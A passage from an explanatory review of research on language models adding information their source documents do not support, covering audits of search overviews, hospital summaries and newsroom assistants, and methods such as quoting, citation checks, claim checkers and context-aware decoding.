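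In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the cited pages.

Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Xu and colleagues had only 74 overviews on health, all from trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues used questions with a median length of 31 words, which often described a complicated situation that Google may not find a page to fit. Xu and colleagues also accepted a claim if any page cited anywhere in the overview supported it. Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages cited for that statement, so they would reject a true statement if the page supporting it was cited elsewhere in the answer.

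The results also depend on the automatic judge. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a classifier that agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the humans found support and the classifier did not. The 56.7% figure includes a correction for such errors, but a correction based on 100 statements can't be very precise.

Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews for accuracy, using criteria written by physicians. Accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the overviews' statements, so readers can't use that support to judge whether an overview is medically sound.

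The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes an earlier analysis in which Oumi, an AI start-up, examined 4,326 searches on behalf of the *New York Times*. When Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that could not be verified from the linked pages also rose, from 37% to 56%. A better model may recall more and so depend less on the pages it cites. Outsiders also can't rule out that Google changed its search or its hidden prompt at the same time. Google responded that the study had "serious holes".

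Oumi reports that about half of the overviews contained facts that the cited sources did not support, close to the 58% from Xu and colleagues. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, which is Oumi's own classifier. If Oumi also used it for this analysis, the classifier's strictness could have raised the unsupported share in both its results and those of Agnoli and colleagues.

Other companies' search tools seem to have similar problems. *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors*, a news report, describes DeepTRACE, an audit led by Pranav Narayanan Venkit of Salesforce that used 303 queries. Between about a quarter and nearly half of the claims in the tools' search modes lacked support in the cited sources. For one tool that writes long research reports, the figure was 97.5%. That rate is so high that I would want to know how the audit matched claims to citations before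 concluding that the tool had made nearly everything up.

### Summaries of hospital records

A wrong addition to a summary of a medical record can affect treatment, and the doctor who reads the summary may not have time to read the record. In a 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patients' notes, in a seven-hospital group. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results. The tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 hospital encounters. The researchers built an automatic detector that split each summary into small units of content. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgements on 5 more, and ran it on the remaining 671. The detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units as hallucinated, or about seven in a typical summary of 60 units.

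A unit can be flagged because the tool invented it, the tool got a date wrong, or the detector made a mistake, so Yesil Science overstates the result by calling the flagged units fabricated. The physicians disagreed with the detector on 9 of the 295 units in the 5 comparison summaries. If the detector erred in the same direction on all nine, the true rate could be about three percentage points higher or lower, and five summaries are too few to rule out a larger error.

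On average, the tool drew on only 5.8% of the notes available for a patient. Yesil Science does not report whether the detector compared the summaries with the full record or only with the notes the tool had used. This matters because a detail from an old letter would be supported by the full record but not by those notes.

When clinicians or researchers used the tool to generate a second version of a summary, only 37.9% of the 385 pairs had the same meaning. New notes may explain some of the changes, but a doctor can't count on a second summary to contain the same facts as the first.

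Physicians' own reports suggest a less serious problem. epocrates, a medical information service, describes a pilot in which a model drafted summaries overnight for physicians to review. The physicians reported missing information at a rate of 25%, factual mistakes at 20% and made-up content at only 2%. These figures aren't comparable with the 11.79% of small units. Physicians also report only the errors they notice, and plausible additions are easy to miss.

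A pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York suggests that fewer edits to AI-written summaries do not mean fewer errors. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones. Senior doctors who later reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts.

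Feedback forms can also fail to separate information a model added from information it got wrong. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians marked 75 of 208 summaries as negative. The reviewers who sorted the written comments used a single category for "hallucination or erroneous information", and a negative mark could also mean that the summary was too long.

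### Assistants for journalists' documents

Journalists need to know which document a claim comes from and who made the claim. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about uploaded documents. The researchers used a collection of 300 documents on the legal battle over TikTok in the United States. About half were news articles, and most of the rest were legal papers. The researchers asked five questions, ranging from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a detailed one about particular court cases. They asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except in ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100.

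One researcher read the 40 responses sentence by sentence and found hallucinations in 12. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. The study reports hallucinations in 6 of 15 responses for ChatGPT and 4 of 10 for Gemini, but its method implies the reverse, because ChatGPT was not used on the largest collection. The averages for each tool also match the study's other totals only if the two counts are swapped. Swapping them would not change the comparison, since both fractions equal 40%.

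Hagar and colleagues suggest that NotebookLM did better because it answers with citations. That may be the reason, but the difference between two hallucinated responses out of 15 and ten out of 25 could also be chance. NotebookLM also differs from the others in its retrieval and hidden prompt, so the study can't show that citations caused the difference.

The tools described documents in ways the text did not support, for example by claiming that an article was "written for a general audience", but they rarely invented names or numbers. The equivalent for the Lyon memo would be to call it "a memo to senior managers" when it names no recipients. The tools also presented opinions as facts, such as a senator's view at a hearing on the dangers of TikTok. In a more serious case, ChatGPT presented the proposed ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited.

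Most of these additions are interpretations and don't look like recalled facts, so a reporter who checks only names, dates and figures would miss them.

Recalled facts did appear in a related experiment, reported in *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert, 2025). The researchers built the document assistant themselves, so they could run several small models through the same search and the same prompts, which an outside auditor of a commercial product can't do. They used two collections, one of 64 articles and reports on the environmental impact of AI and one of 292 legal and business documents about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeenshire, Scotland.

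Each report got 1 point for every minor hallucination, 2 for every major one and 3 for every critical one. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B averaged 1.5 points per report on the golf course collection and 22.5 on the one about AI and the environment, where it often referred to documents and facts that its search had never retrieved. Qwen 3 14B averaged 1.0 and 1.8 on the same collections. Both models used the same system, so the large difference on AI and the environment must come mainly from the models.

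The researchers suggest that GPT-OSS added more on AI and the environment because its training data contained much more about that subject. This fits the idea that a model adds what it already knows. If so, a company could test an assistant on obscure internal papers, find few additions, and then get many more when employees use it on well-known subjects. The evidence is thin, because only one model showed the effect strongly and the two collections also differed in their kinds of document and in the task. Replacing the names in the environmental reports with unfamiliar ones, as Liu and colleagues did with test questions, would better test whether memory was the cause.

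## Trials of quotation, citation and checking

A newsroom or hospital usually can't retrain the model behind its document assistant, but it can ask the model for evidence or check each answer before anyone reads it. These methods add anywhere from a few sentences per answer to dozens of model calls.

### Quoting before answering

For documents longer than 20,000 tokens, Anthropic recommends a two-step prompt. The model first copies the relevant passages word for word, or reports that it found none. It then answers from those quotations alone. With the Lyon memo, the first step would return the memo's only sentence, which doesn't support a remark about south-eastern France.

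Anthropic's blog post *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) describes a trial in which Claude Instant 1.2, a fast model of the time, answered multiple-choice questions about long documents with and without first collecting quotations in a "scratchpad". Maginative's *Anthropic Shares Techniques to Optimize Claude's 100K Context Window for Better Recall* reports that the quotations improved accuracy in every head-to-head comparison and made answers slightly slower. A bilingual copy of the post adds that the scratchpad and worked examples could lower accuracy when the answer was near the end of the document. The trial supports quoting as a way to find facts in long texts, but because the questions were multiple-choice, it is only weak evidence that quoting reduces additions of outside information.

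The method works less well on short documents. Anthropic's *Minimizing hallucinations*, an older guide, warns that Claude is more likely to invent quotations when a document has fewer than 300 words, and the memo has nine words. The guide suggests automatically searching the source for each quotation, allowing for harmless edits such as a name in brackets after a pronoun.

Newer models don't always copy exactly either. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a test on ten interview transcripts, in which models listed the parents' concerns and gave a quotation for each one. DeepSeek-V3.2 copied 95.0% of its quotations exactly, GPT-5.4 46.9% and Gemini 3 Flash 40.6%. Ignoring punctuation raised GPT-5.4 and Gemini to 59.4% each. The prompt asked for the parents' own words but did not demand exact copying,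 so many of the mismatches may be light paraphrases. Developers who plan to check quotations by text search should ask for them "word for word".

VerbatimRAG, an open-source system described in *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), returns only passages copied from the source documents. It can't add outside information, such as the fact that Lyon is in France, because its answers contain no newly written text. Readers have to connect the excerpts themselves, and an excerpt can still mislead out of context.

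As a compromise, *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) prompts a model to write an answer that copies heavily from the source. Another prompt tells a model to review that answer, remove any facts the source lacks, and request more copying if too little of the text comes from the source. Each round of review requires at least two more model calls.

### "According to" prompts

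Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, tried a much cheaper request. They added a sentence to each question telling the model to use only information "that can be attributed to Wikipedia". They supplied no document, so the model had to recall Wikipedia from its training. To measure the effect, they counted how much of each answer matched Wikipedia exactly:

> QUIP-Score = 25-character strings in the answer that occur in Wikipedia ÷ all 25-character strings in the answer

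On one set of factual questions, the added sentence raised ChatGPT's QUIP-Score from 32.8% to 37.0%, and its share of correct answers from 32.9% to 33.9%. Asking it to use Reddit instead lowered the QUIP-Score to 26.5%. The added sentence worked for large models but not for the smallest ones.

Answers with more quoted text were also more reliable. Weller and colleagues checked samples by hand and found hallucinations in 20% of the answers that scored below 25% and in 6% of those that scored above 75%. But a model can sound more like Wikipedia and still be wrong. A small model given the instruction completed Smokey Bear's slogan about forest fires as "Only you can remember".

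This method steers what a model draws from its parametric knowledge but does not keep it within a supplied source. If the Lyon memo is in the prompt, "according to the memo" is a grounding instruction, whereas "according to Wikipedia" is close to a request for the France sentence. Weller and colleagues suggested combining their phrase with retrieval but did not test the combination. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) later used the QUIP-Score in work on training models to quote.

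### A citation for every statement

Asking language models for citations is now routine, and much of the research on it builds on a test called ALCE. Gao, Yen and colleagues introduced ALCE in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). In their standard method, a search program finds five 100-word passages. The prompt contains the numbered passages, two worked examples and an instruction to cite passages for the statements in the answer. A separate model then checks the citations and calculates two scores.

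- **Citation recall** is the share of sentences that their cited passages fully support.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that belong to a fully supported sentence and are relevant to it. A citation is irrelevant if the passage doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations support it without that passage.

Suppose the opening paraphrase of the memo cites both the memo and a holiday calendar. Recall is 1 because the memo supports the whole sentence, and precision is 1/2 because only one of the two citations supports it.

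The table gives recall and then precision for the two strongest models of the time.

| Questions | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous factual questions (ASQA) | 73.6% / 72.5% | 68.5% / 75.6% |
| "How" and "why" questions (ELI5) | 51.1% / 50.0% | 44.0% / 50.1% |
| Questions with a list as the answer (QAMPARI) | 20.5% / 20.9% | 25.9% / 27.0% |

About half the sentences in the explanatory answers therefore lacked full support from the passages they cited. These models are old, but the audits of Google's AI Overviews showed that unsupported citations remain common.

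Gao and colleagues also had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. Average recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8% on ASQA and from 51.1% to 69.3% on ELI5. Part of this gain comes from using the same score to choose answers and to measure success. On the ASQA answers that people also judged, recall rose by 8.6 points according to the automatic checker but by only 4.6 according to the human judges. On ELI5, the two gains were closer, at 10.2 and 8.9 points. The method requires generating four answers instead of one and checking the citations in each.

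In another condition, ChatGPT answered without passages, and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. On ELI5, these answers from memory covered more of the reference claims than answers written with passages (18.6% against 12.0%), but their citation recall was only 15.5%. Gao and colleagues found that the answers were often correct but didn't resemble any passage the search had found.

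ALCE does not show whether asking for citations makes a model add less outside information. Gao and colleagues required citations whenever they supplied passages, so they did not compare answers written from the same passages with and without that request.

Later tests score units smaller than a sentence. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes ALiiCE, which splits sentences into claims and checks the citations for each claim. If the France sentence cites the memo, its citation recall is 0 under ALCE's rule, because the memo doesn't support the whole sentence. If each claim were checked separately, two of its three claims would pass.

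Citations can be fairly cheap. Anthropic's built-in citations feature may use extra input tokens, but the quoted text in the output is free.

### Correct citations for remembered answers

A citation can be correct even though the model did not use the cited document. Suppose the prompt contains the memo and a company directory that lists "Lyon, France". The model writes "in France" from its training data, then cites the directory because the words match. The directory supports the claim, but the model would have written it without the directory.

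Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They consider a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and influenced it. The difference between a correct citation and a faithful one matters most when the directory lacks the answer or is wrong. A reader who has checked several correct citations may trust the next one, although the model could again be writing from memory and citing the nearest match.

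To look for post-rationalization, they tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained for retrieval.

1. The model answered a question from five passages and cited them.
2. The researchers copied a cited phrase, usually two to four tokens long, to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answered again, and they checked whether it now cited the altered passage.

It did so in 12% of cases when the altered passage was random, in 57% when it was relevant but had not been cited before, and in 55% when the first answer had already cited it for something else.

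Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control missing from the original: the same prompt without the copied words. The control matters most for passages that the first answer had already cited. If a citation anywhere in the new answer counts, the model cites these passages 100% of the time even without the copied words, so a high citation rate for them is not evidence of post-rationalization.

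For relevant passages that the first answer hadn't cited, four copied words moved the citation for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of the claims in three collections of questions about Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in RAGTruth's questions. The control rate for these passages is zero, because removing the copied words restores the original prompt. These rates are far below the other study's 57%, but the two studies used different models and counting rules, so the gap doesn't show that newer models cite more faithfully.

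In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer and cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation for the result. Once they have added the words, the passage does contain them, so a model told to use only the passages may be following that instruction. A moved citation also doesn't prove that the answer came from memory, because the model may have read about Ledger in the right article and then chosen its citation by matching words.

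Wallat and colleagues propose a more direct test, which they did not run, of changing the fact in the cited document and checking whether the model's answer changes. If the directory listed "Lyon, Belgium" and the model still wrote "in France" and cited the directory, the citation would clearly be unfaithful.

Training a model to give better answers doesn't necessarily improve its citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited measurably more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse on RAGTruth.

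### Judging the source before answering

A system can also check whether the source contains enough information before answering. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a source sufficient if someone could give a plausible, definite answer from it. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A source that also said Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille would be sufficient.

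Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 93% of 115 hand-labelled examples correctly. Joren and colleagues built their three-step working system with FLAMe, a smaller and cheaper model that got 88% right.

1. FLAMe reads the source in chunks of up to 1,600 tokens and labels it sufficient if any chunk is.
2. The answering model estimates the probability that its own answer is correct.
3. A simple statistical formula combines the label and the estimate into a risk of error. The system declines to answer if the risk is above a limit that the developer sets.

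Among the questions the models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, compared with using the model's own confidence alone. The gain varied between question collections. Gemma 2 27B gained more than 10% on HotpotQA at the strictest settings but nothing on Musique, a harder collection where it got few answers right to begin with.

The first step is weak on questions that combine several facts. If one chunk names the new head of the Lyon office and another gives her previous job, neither chunk alone is sufficient to answer what the new head did before.

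A simpler system would decline whenever the source is insufficient. Joren and colleagues reject this because models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, through lucky guesses, inference or memory. They want correct answers, including those that draw on parametric knowledge. A company that wants answers only from its files would count many of those correct answers as failures, as Rosario and colleagues did in their audit of document assistants. The simpler system is the better choice for that company, although it would refuse some questions needlessly. On the hand-labelled examples, FLAMe wrongly rejected 6.5% of the sufficient sources.

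Neither version helps with summaries. A memo always contains enough information for a summary of itself, so the check would approve the request and the model could still add Paul Meyer. The method also requires at least one extra reading of the source per question. To estimate the open models' confidence, Joren and colleagues had them write 20 answers to each question and then judge whether those answers were right. This would be too expensive with commercial models, so they asked those models for the two most likely answers and a probability for each.

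### Checking each claim against the source

After the model has answered, a claim checker receives the source and one claim, and decides whether the source supports the claim. MiniCheck, an established checker, was trained on artificial examples. Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) built HalluGuard from the small model Qwen3-4B. It first writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict and a short justification that refers to the source. A person can read this justification and disagree with it, whereas a hidden-state probe gives only a score.

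The table shows balanced accuracy on claims from RAGTruth and average balanced accuracy across a benchmark of 11 datasets that includes RAGTruth. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Checker | RAGTruth | All 11 collections |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck 7B | 84.0% | 77.4% |
| HalluGuard 4B | 84.0% | 75.7% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-4B without the special training | 83.7% | 73.8% |

Small checkers can evidently match a much larger general model. On RAGTruth, however, HalluGuard's special training added only 0.3 points to Qwen3-4B's score. Reasoning made a far bigger difference: without it, HalluGuard's average fell from 75.7% to 67.6%, so a developer has to spend compute on a passage of reasoning about every claim.

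Balanced accuracy hides a practical problem. HalluGuard caught 984 of RAGTruth's 1,266 unsupported claims, or 78%, but it also flagged 1,396 of the 15,045 supported ones. As a result, 59% of its flags were wrong. This happens because supported claims are so much more common:

> share of flags that are right = b × c ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of claims that are unsupported, c is the share of those that the checker catches, and f is the share of supported claims that it flags by mistake. For HalluGuard on RAGTruth, b is 7.8%, c is 77.7% and f is 9.3%, so only 41% of the flags are right. If half the claims were unsupported, 89% of the same checker's flags would be right. A developer can therefore trust each flag less when the answering model makes fewer unsupported claims.

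HalluGuard and MiniCheck, like the support score, will probably treat the France sentence and the Meyer sentence the same way, so someone still has to decide what to do with each.

### Deleting, replacing or rewriting

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three ways of handling responses flagged by a hallucination detector. The detector flagged 916 of the 2,700 responses in RAGTruth's test set. Human annotators had found hallucinations in 740 of these and none in the other 176. The detector missed another 203 responses with hallucinations, so the system never repaired them.

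A program then split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims, and Qwen-2.5-32B estimated the probability that the source supported each one. The 3,014 claims with a probability below 50% were sent for repair in three versions of the experiment.

- **Deletion** removed the claim.
- **Replacement** substituted the most similar piece of source text, or removed the claim if that text failed a check.
- **Rewriting** asked a smaller model to correct the claim. If the new version failed the check, the system tried replacement and then deletion.

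The check rejected new text that contained names, dates or numbers missing from the source, and tested again whether the source supported it.

In one example, the source reports that a woman could face 15 years in prison, and the claim adds that she "was arrested on March 26". Deleting the claim also removed the correct prison term. Replacing it restored the source's sentence, and rewriting it produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

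Three models then judged the repaired answers. The table shows how much each repair reduced the share of answers judged to contain a hallucination, in percentage points, and how much of the original answers it kept. The text figure for replacement is calculated from the study's separate results for clean and faulty answers.

| Repair | Qwen judge | Llama judge | Gemma judge | Claims kept | Text kept |
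|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 | 62.0% | 64.3% |
| Replacement | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 | 71.6% | about 75% |
| Rewriting | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 | 79.3% | 80.1% |

According to every judge, deletion reduced hallucination most, while rewriting kept the most content. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the measured size of their effects, because the judges were poor at recognising clean answers. Of the 176 answers in which annotators had found no errors, the Qwen judge accepted only 25.6% and the Gemma judge 2.3%.

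Content that the study counts as retained is not necessarily useful. For example, replacement swapped a claim about a restaurant's "classy and casual" ambiance for a sentence calling the menu "too scattered and overwhelming". The study did not measure whether any of the repaired answers were complete, readable or helpful.

The Lyon memo shows why that matters. Suppose the checker examines the sentence about Paul Meyer.

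| Repair | Result | Support score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lena Ortiz will lead the Lyon office from March, replacing Paul Meyer. | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Delete only the Meyer claim | Lena Ortiz will lead the Lyon office from March. | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| Delete "from March, replacing Paul Meyer" | Lena Ortiz will lead the Lyon office. | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| Replace with the memo's sentence | Lena Ortiz will lead the Lyon office from March. | 2/2 = 1.00 |
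| Rewrite carelessly | Lena Ortiz will lead the Lyon office from March, replacing its current head. | 2/3 = 0.67 |

Deleting only the Meyer claim is the best choice because the memo has nothing to correct it with. Replacement gives the same sentence here because the memo is so short. The careless rewrite contains no new name, date or number, so only the second test of support could catch it. Deleting the whole phrase still gets a perfect score, even though it also removes the starting date, which the reader may have needed most.

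Mulakkayala and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. They could match 6,921 of the claims to human annotations, and the annotators had marked 1,206 of these as at least partly unsupported. The checker flagged 2,584 claims, but the annotators had found nothing wrong with 1,549 of those. Deleting every flagged claim would raise the share of supported claims from 82.6% to 96.1%, but it would also remove 27% of the sound claims. The system edited 83.5% of the answers that the annotators had found nothing wrong with.

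Deletion is also a poor repair when the unsupported claim is the whole answer. If someone asks who Lena Ortiz is replacing and the model replies "Paul Meyer", deleting the claim leaves no answer. The useful reply is that the memo doesn't name anyone, but none of the three repairs adds that. Anthropic recommends having the model leave empty brackets wherever it removes an unsupported claim from a draft. The brackets at least show an editor that something is missing, so the editor can ask the Lyon office.

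## Trials of changed decoding and training

Besides using prompts and checkers, a developer with access to a model's token scores or weights can change how it chooses each word or train it further. Ideally, the model's answers would then stay within the source even without an instruction to do so. Many trials of these methods don't test this, because all their prompts tell the model to use the document.

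### Comparing scores with and without the document

Contrastive decoding, which Zhao and colleagues used for images, also works with text. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, compare the scores for the next word with and without the document. They call this context-aware decoding, or CAD:

> adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with the document − a × score without it

When a is 0, the formula gives ordinary decoding.

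Suppose a document contains a new fact and the model learned an old one in training. The document's word scores 2.0 with the document and 0.0 without it. The word learned in training scores 2.5 with the document and 3.0 without it. If these are the only two candidates, the results are as follows.

| a | Document's word | Remembered word | Probability of the document's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.38 |
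| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 |

With ordinary decoding, the remembered word wins with a probability of 0.62. The two words tie when a is 0.2.

Shi and colleagues tested CAD on summarization with the neutral prompt "Summarize the article in one sentence." One article reports the death of an Irish actor called Lally. Ordinary decoding produced "Westminister actor Pat Lally" and gave his age as 82. With CAD, the summary called him "Actor Lally, best known for Glenroe and Ballykissangel", two series that the article names.

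Context-aware decoding (CAD) improved the automatic factuality scores of all eight models tested on summarising articles from XSum and a second news collection. LLaMA 30B's score on XSum rose from 47.7 to 66.4. The score of FLAN-T5 11B, which is more like today's chat models because it was instruction-trained, rose only from 29.8 to 35.0. No human annotators checked the summaries, so the trial doesn't show how many of the removed additions were true.

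CAD had its largest effect on questions about documents in which researchers had replaced the answer with a false one. On these questions, it raised the share of LLaMA 30B's answers that matched the document from 9.6% to 37.7%. With the original documents, it lowered FLAN-T5 11B's accuracy from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues attribute this loss to FLAN-T5's earlier training on the same questions, but later work points to a more general cause.

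### How the comparison breaks right answers

CAD favours words that the document makes more likely. If the model would have given the right answer anyway, the document can't make that answer much more likely, so CAD may choose another word from the document instead.

Suppose a company directory lists "Lyon, France" and a user asks which country the office is in. "France" scores 5.0 with the directory and 4.5 without it, because the model already associates Lyon with France. "Lyon" scores 4.0 with the directory and 1.0 without it. Ordinary decoding chooses "France" with a probability of 0.73. If a is 1, the scores become 5.5 for "France" and 7.0 for "Lyon", so decoding chooses "Lyon", the wrong answer, with a probability of 0.82.

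Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, found that context-aware decoding (CAD) can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. They asked Llama 3.1 8B who plays Zoey in the film *I Love You, Man* and supplied a passage containing "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". The model named the actress with ordinary decoding but the character with CAD. When given ordinary passages, the models using CAD answered incorrectly 7.1% of the questions they had got right without it.

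Newer variants are meant to avoid this by adjusting the strength of the comparison. At every word, AdaCAD multiplies *a* by a measure, from 0 to 1, of how far the two sets of probabilities differ, so *a* shrinks towards 0 when the document and the model's memory agree. CoCoA also accounts for the model's confidence.

Lee and colleagues propose factorized contrastive decoding (FCD), which makes two comparisons instead of one. The first uses a copy of the prompt that replaces "Answer the question using the passage" with an instruction to ignore the passage and use the model's own knowledge. The second uses a copy that keeps the original instruction but contains an unrelated passage.

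> adjusted score = full-prompt score + 1.0 × (full-prompt score − score with the opposite instruction) + 0.5 × (full-prompt score − score with the other passage)

The table gives average scores for six chat models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. For passages with a false statement, a higher score means the model repeated that statement more often.

| Method | Passages with a false statement | Ordinary passages |
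|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 |
| FCD | 67.4 | 75.5 |

FCD gets most of CAD's benefit. Its slight apparent improvement on ordinary answers comes from a single model, Mistral 7B, whose long answers FCD shortened, and short answers score higher. Without Mistral, FCD loses about 0.4 points on ordinary passages, while CAD loses 2.6. On Qwen3 32B, a larger model tested separately, FCD lost 2.2 points and CAD lost 5.6. FCD takes 3.1 times as long as ordinary decoding.

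All these methods make a model more likely to repeat the document's contents, including its errors. Lee and colleagues therefore advise developers to check passages from sources they don't control before using FCD. The methods also require the model's scores for every possible next word, which companies often don't provide for their commercial models.

### Decoding compared with a stricter instruction

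The standard prompt in the FCD trial directs the model to the passage but doesn't forbid outside knowledge. Lee and colleagues also tried a full grounding instruction, which told the model to use only the passage "even if the passage contradicts what you know". The table shows scores on two collections of passages that contain false statements.

| Collection | Standard prompt | Strict prompt | Standard prompt with FCD | Strict prompt with FCD |
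|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 56.9 | 60.3 | 64.9 | 66.8 |
| FaithEval | 63.6 | 64.8 | 70.0 | 72.1 |

Changing the decoding helped more than making the prompt stricter, and combining the two worked best. The prompt still made a difference of about two points after the decoding was changed, so these models still depended partly on their instructions. FCD can't be tested with a neutral prompt because it requires an instruction about the passage that it can reverse.

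The same study measured how strongly the instruction and the passage each influence the answer. For questions with a false passage, the researchers calculated the odds of the model giving the passage's answer rather than the one it remembered. In a typical model, replacing "use the passage" with "ignore the passage" divided these odds by about 90. The passage's answer usually remained more likely even then, because the odds had favoured it so heavily. Replacing the passage itself had a far larger effect.

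Llama 3.1 8B was the exception. With the standard prompt, the odds favoured the passage's answer by roughly 490 to 1, but the opposite instruction reduced them to about 1.5 to 1. These figures are approximate because they combine medians. Careful wording is therefore especially important for developers who use this model.

### A method that goes back to memory

Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, want a model to answer from memory in some cases instead of following the document. They are concerned about documents that contain related details but not the answer, and that lead a model to drop a correct answer it would have given without them. In one example, a model is asked when the United States normalised relations with China. Without the document, it correctly answers 1 January 1979. With the document, which mentions an announcement in 1978, it answers "1978".

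Their method, NWCAD, chooses between sources of scores at each word.

1. If the scores with and without the document lead to similar probabilities, and the model is confident without the document, the program uses the scores without it.
2. Otherwise, if the model has even a slight preference when it has the document, the program uses the scores with it.
3. If neither applies, the program uses a CAD-type comparison.

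The third case covers only 1% to 2% of words, so most of the work is choosing when to use the document at all.

On test questions designed for this problem, NWCAD beat the CAD-type methods by 7 to more than 40 points. Its advantage over ordinary decoding can be much smaller. In a test with 100 misleading documents, Llama 3.1 8B answered 50% of the questions correctly without the document, 29% with the document and ordinary decoding, and 31% with the document and NWCAD. When Lee and colleagues tested NWCAD on their own collections, it changed the scores by at most 0.3 points.

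NWCAD could also undo a grounding instruction without the developer noticing. The prompt with the document tells the model to answer "Using only the references above", but the prompt without the document has no such restriction. Whenever NWCAD chooses a word using the second prompt's scores, the restriction has no effect on that word. With the misleading documents, this happened for 74% of words. This may suit someone who wants a correct answer from any source, but a company that wants answers only from its files would rather be told that the document doesn't give the date.

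### Weakening or removing stored knowledge

A program can also reduce the contribution of the layers that seem to hold knowledge from training. Sun and colleagues tried this after finding that some late feed-forward layers contribute more to hallucinated text than to other text. Their method, AARF, weakens those layers and strengthens the copying heads when their detector finds a high risk that a word is hallucinated.

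In the earlier example with weakened attention heads, "in" scored 1.6 and "from" scored 1.5, so the model began to add a remark about France. Halving the memory contribution as well changes the scores to 0.85 for "in" and 1.25 for "from", so the model gives the starting date instead.

Sun and colleagues report that AARF reduced hallucinations to some extent, based on GPT-4o's comparison of the changed answers with the originals. But feed-forward layers also contribute grammar and word meanings, so weakening them too much could make a summary worse.

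Pruning is a less selective way to remove stored information. It sets many of a model's weights to zero, usually to make the model smaller and faster. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues removed half the weights of five models and compared the pruned models' summaries with the originals'. The three prompts were neutral, for example "Give me a short summary of the below", so the study is more relevant than most to what a model adds by default.

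The pruned models had a significantly lower hallucination risk in 284 of 300 comparisons, according to automatic measures. People also compared pairs of summaries for 100 news articles. The table shows how often they chose each model's summary as the worse one in each respect.

| Model | More hallucination | More missing information | More repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 31 | 5 | 0 |
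| Llama 2 7B, pruned | 14 | 18 | 9 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B, pruned | 10 | 13 | 5 |

Pruning clearly helped Llama 2, but for Mistral the difference of two summaries could easily be due to chance. However, both pruned models left out more information and repeated themselves more.

Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that pruning removes parametric knowledge, which forces the model to rely more on the document. In support of this, they found that summaries that shared more words with the source tended to have a lower hallucination risk, and that heavily pruned models copied more. The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all of the results. As they removed more of Llama 2's weights, the measured risk fell steadily, but the overlap with the source fell at first and rose only once they had removed more than 30% of the weights. They also didn't test whether the pruned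 models had lost the facts that the original models added.

### Learning from an artificial task

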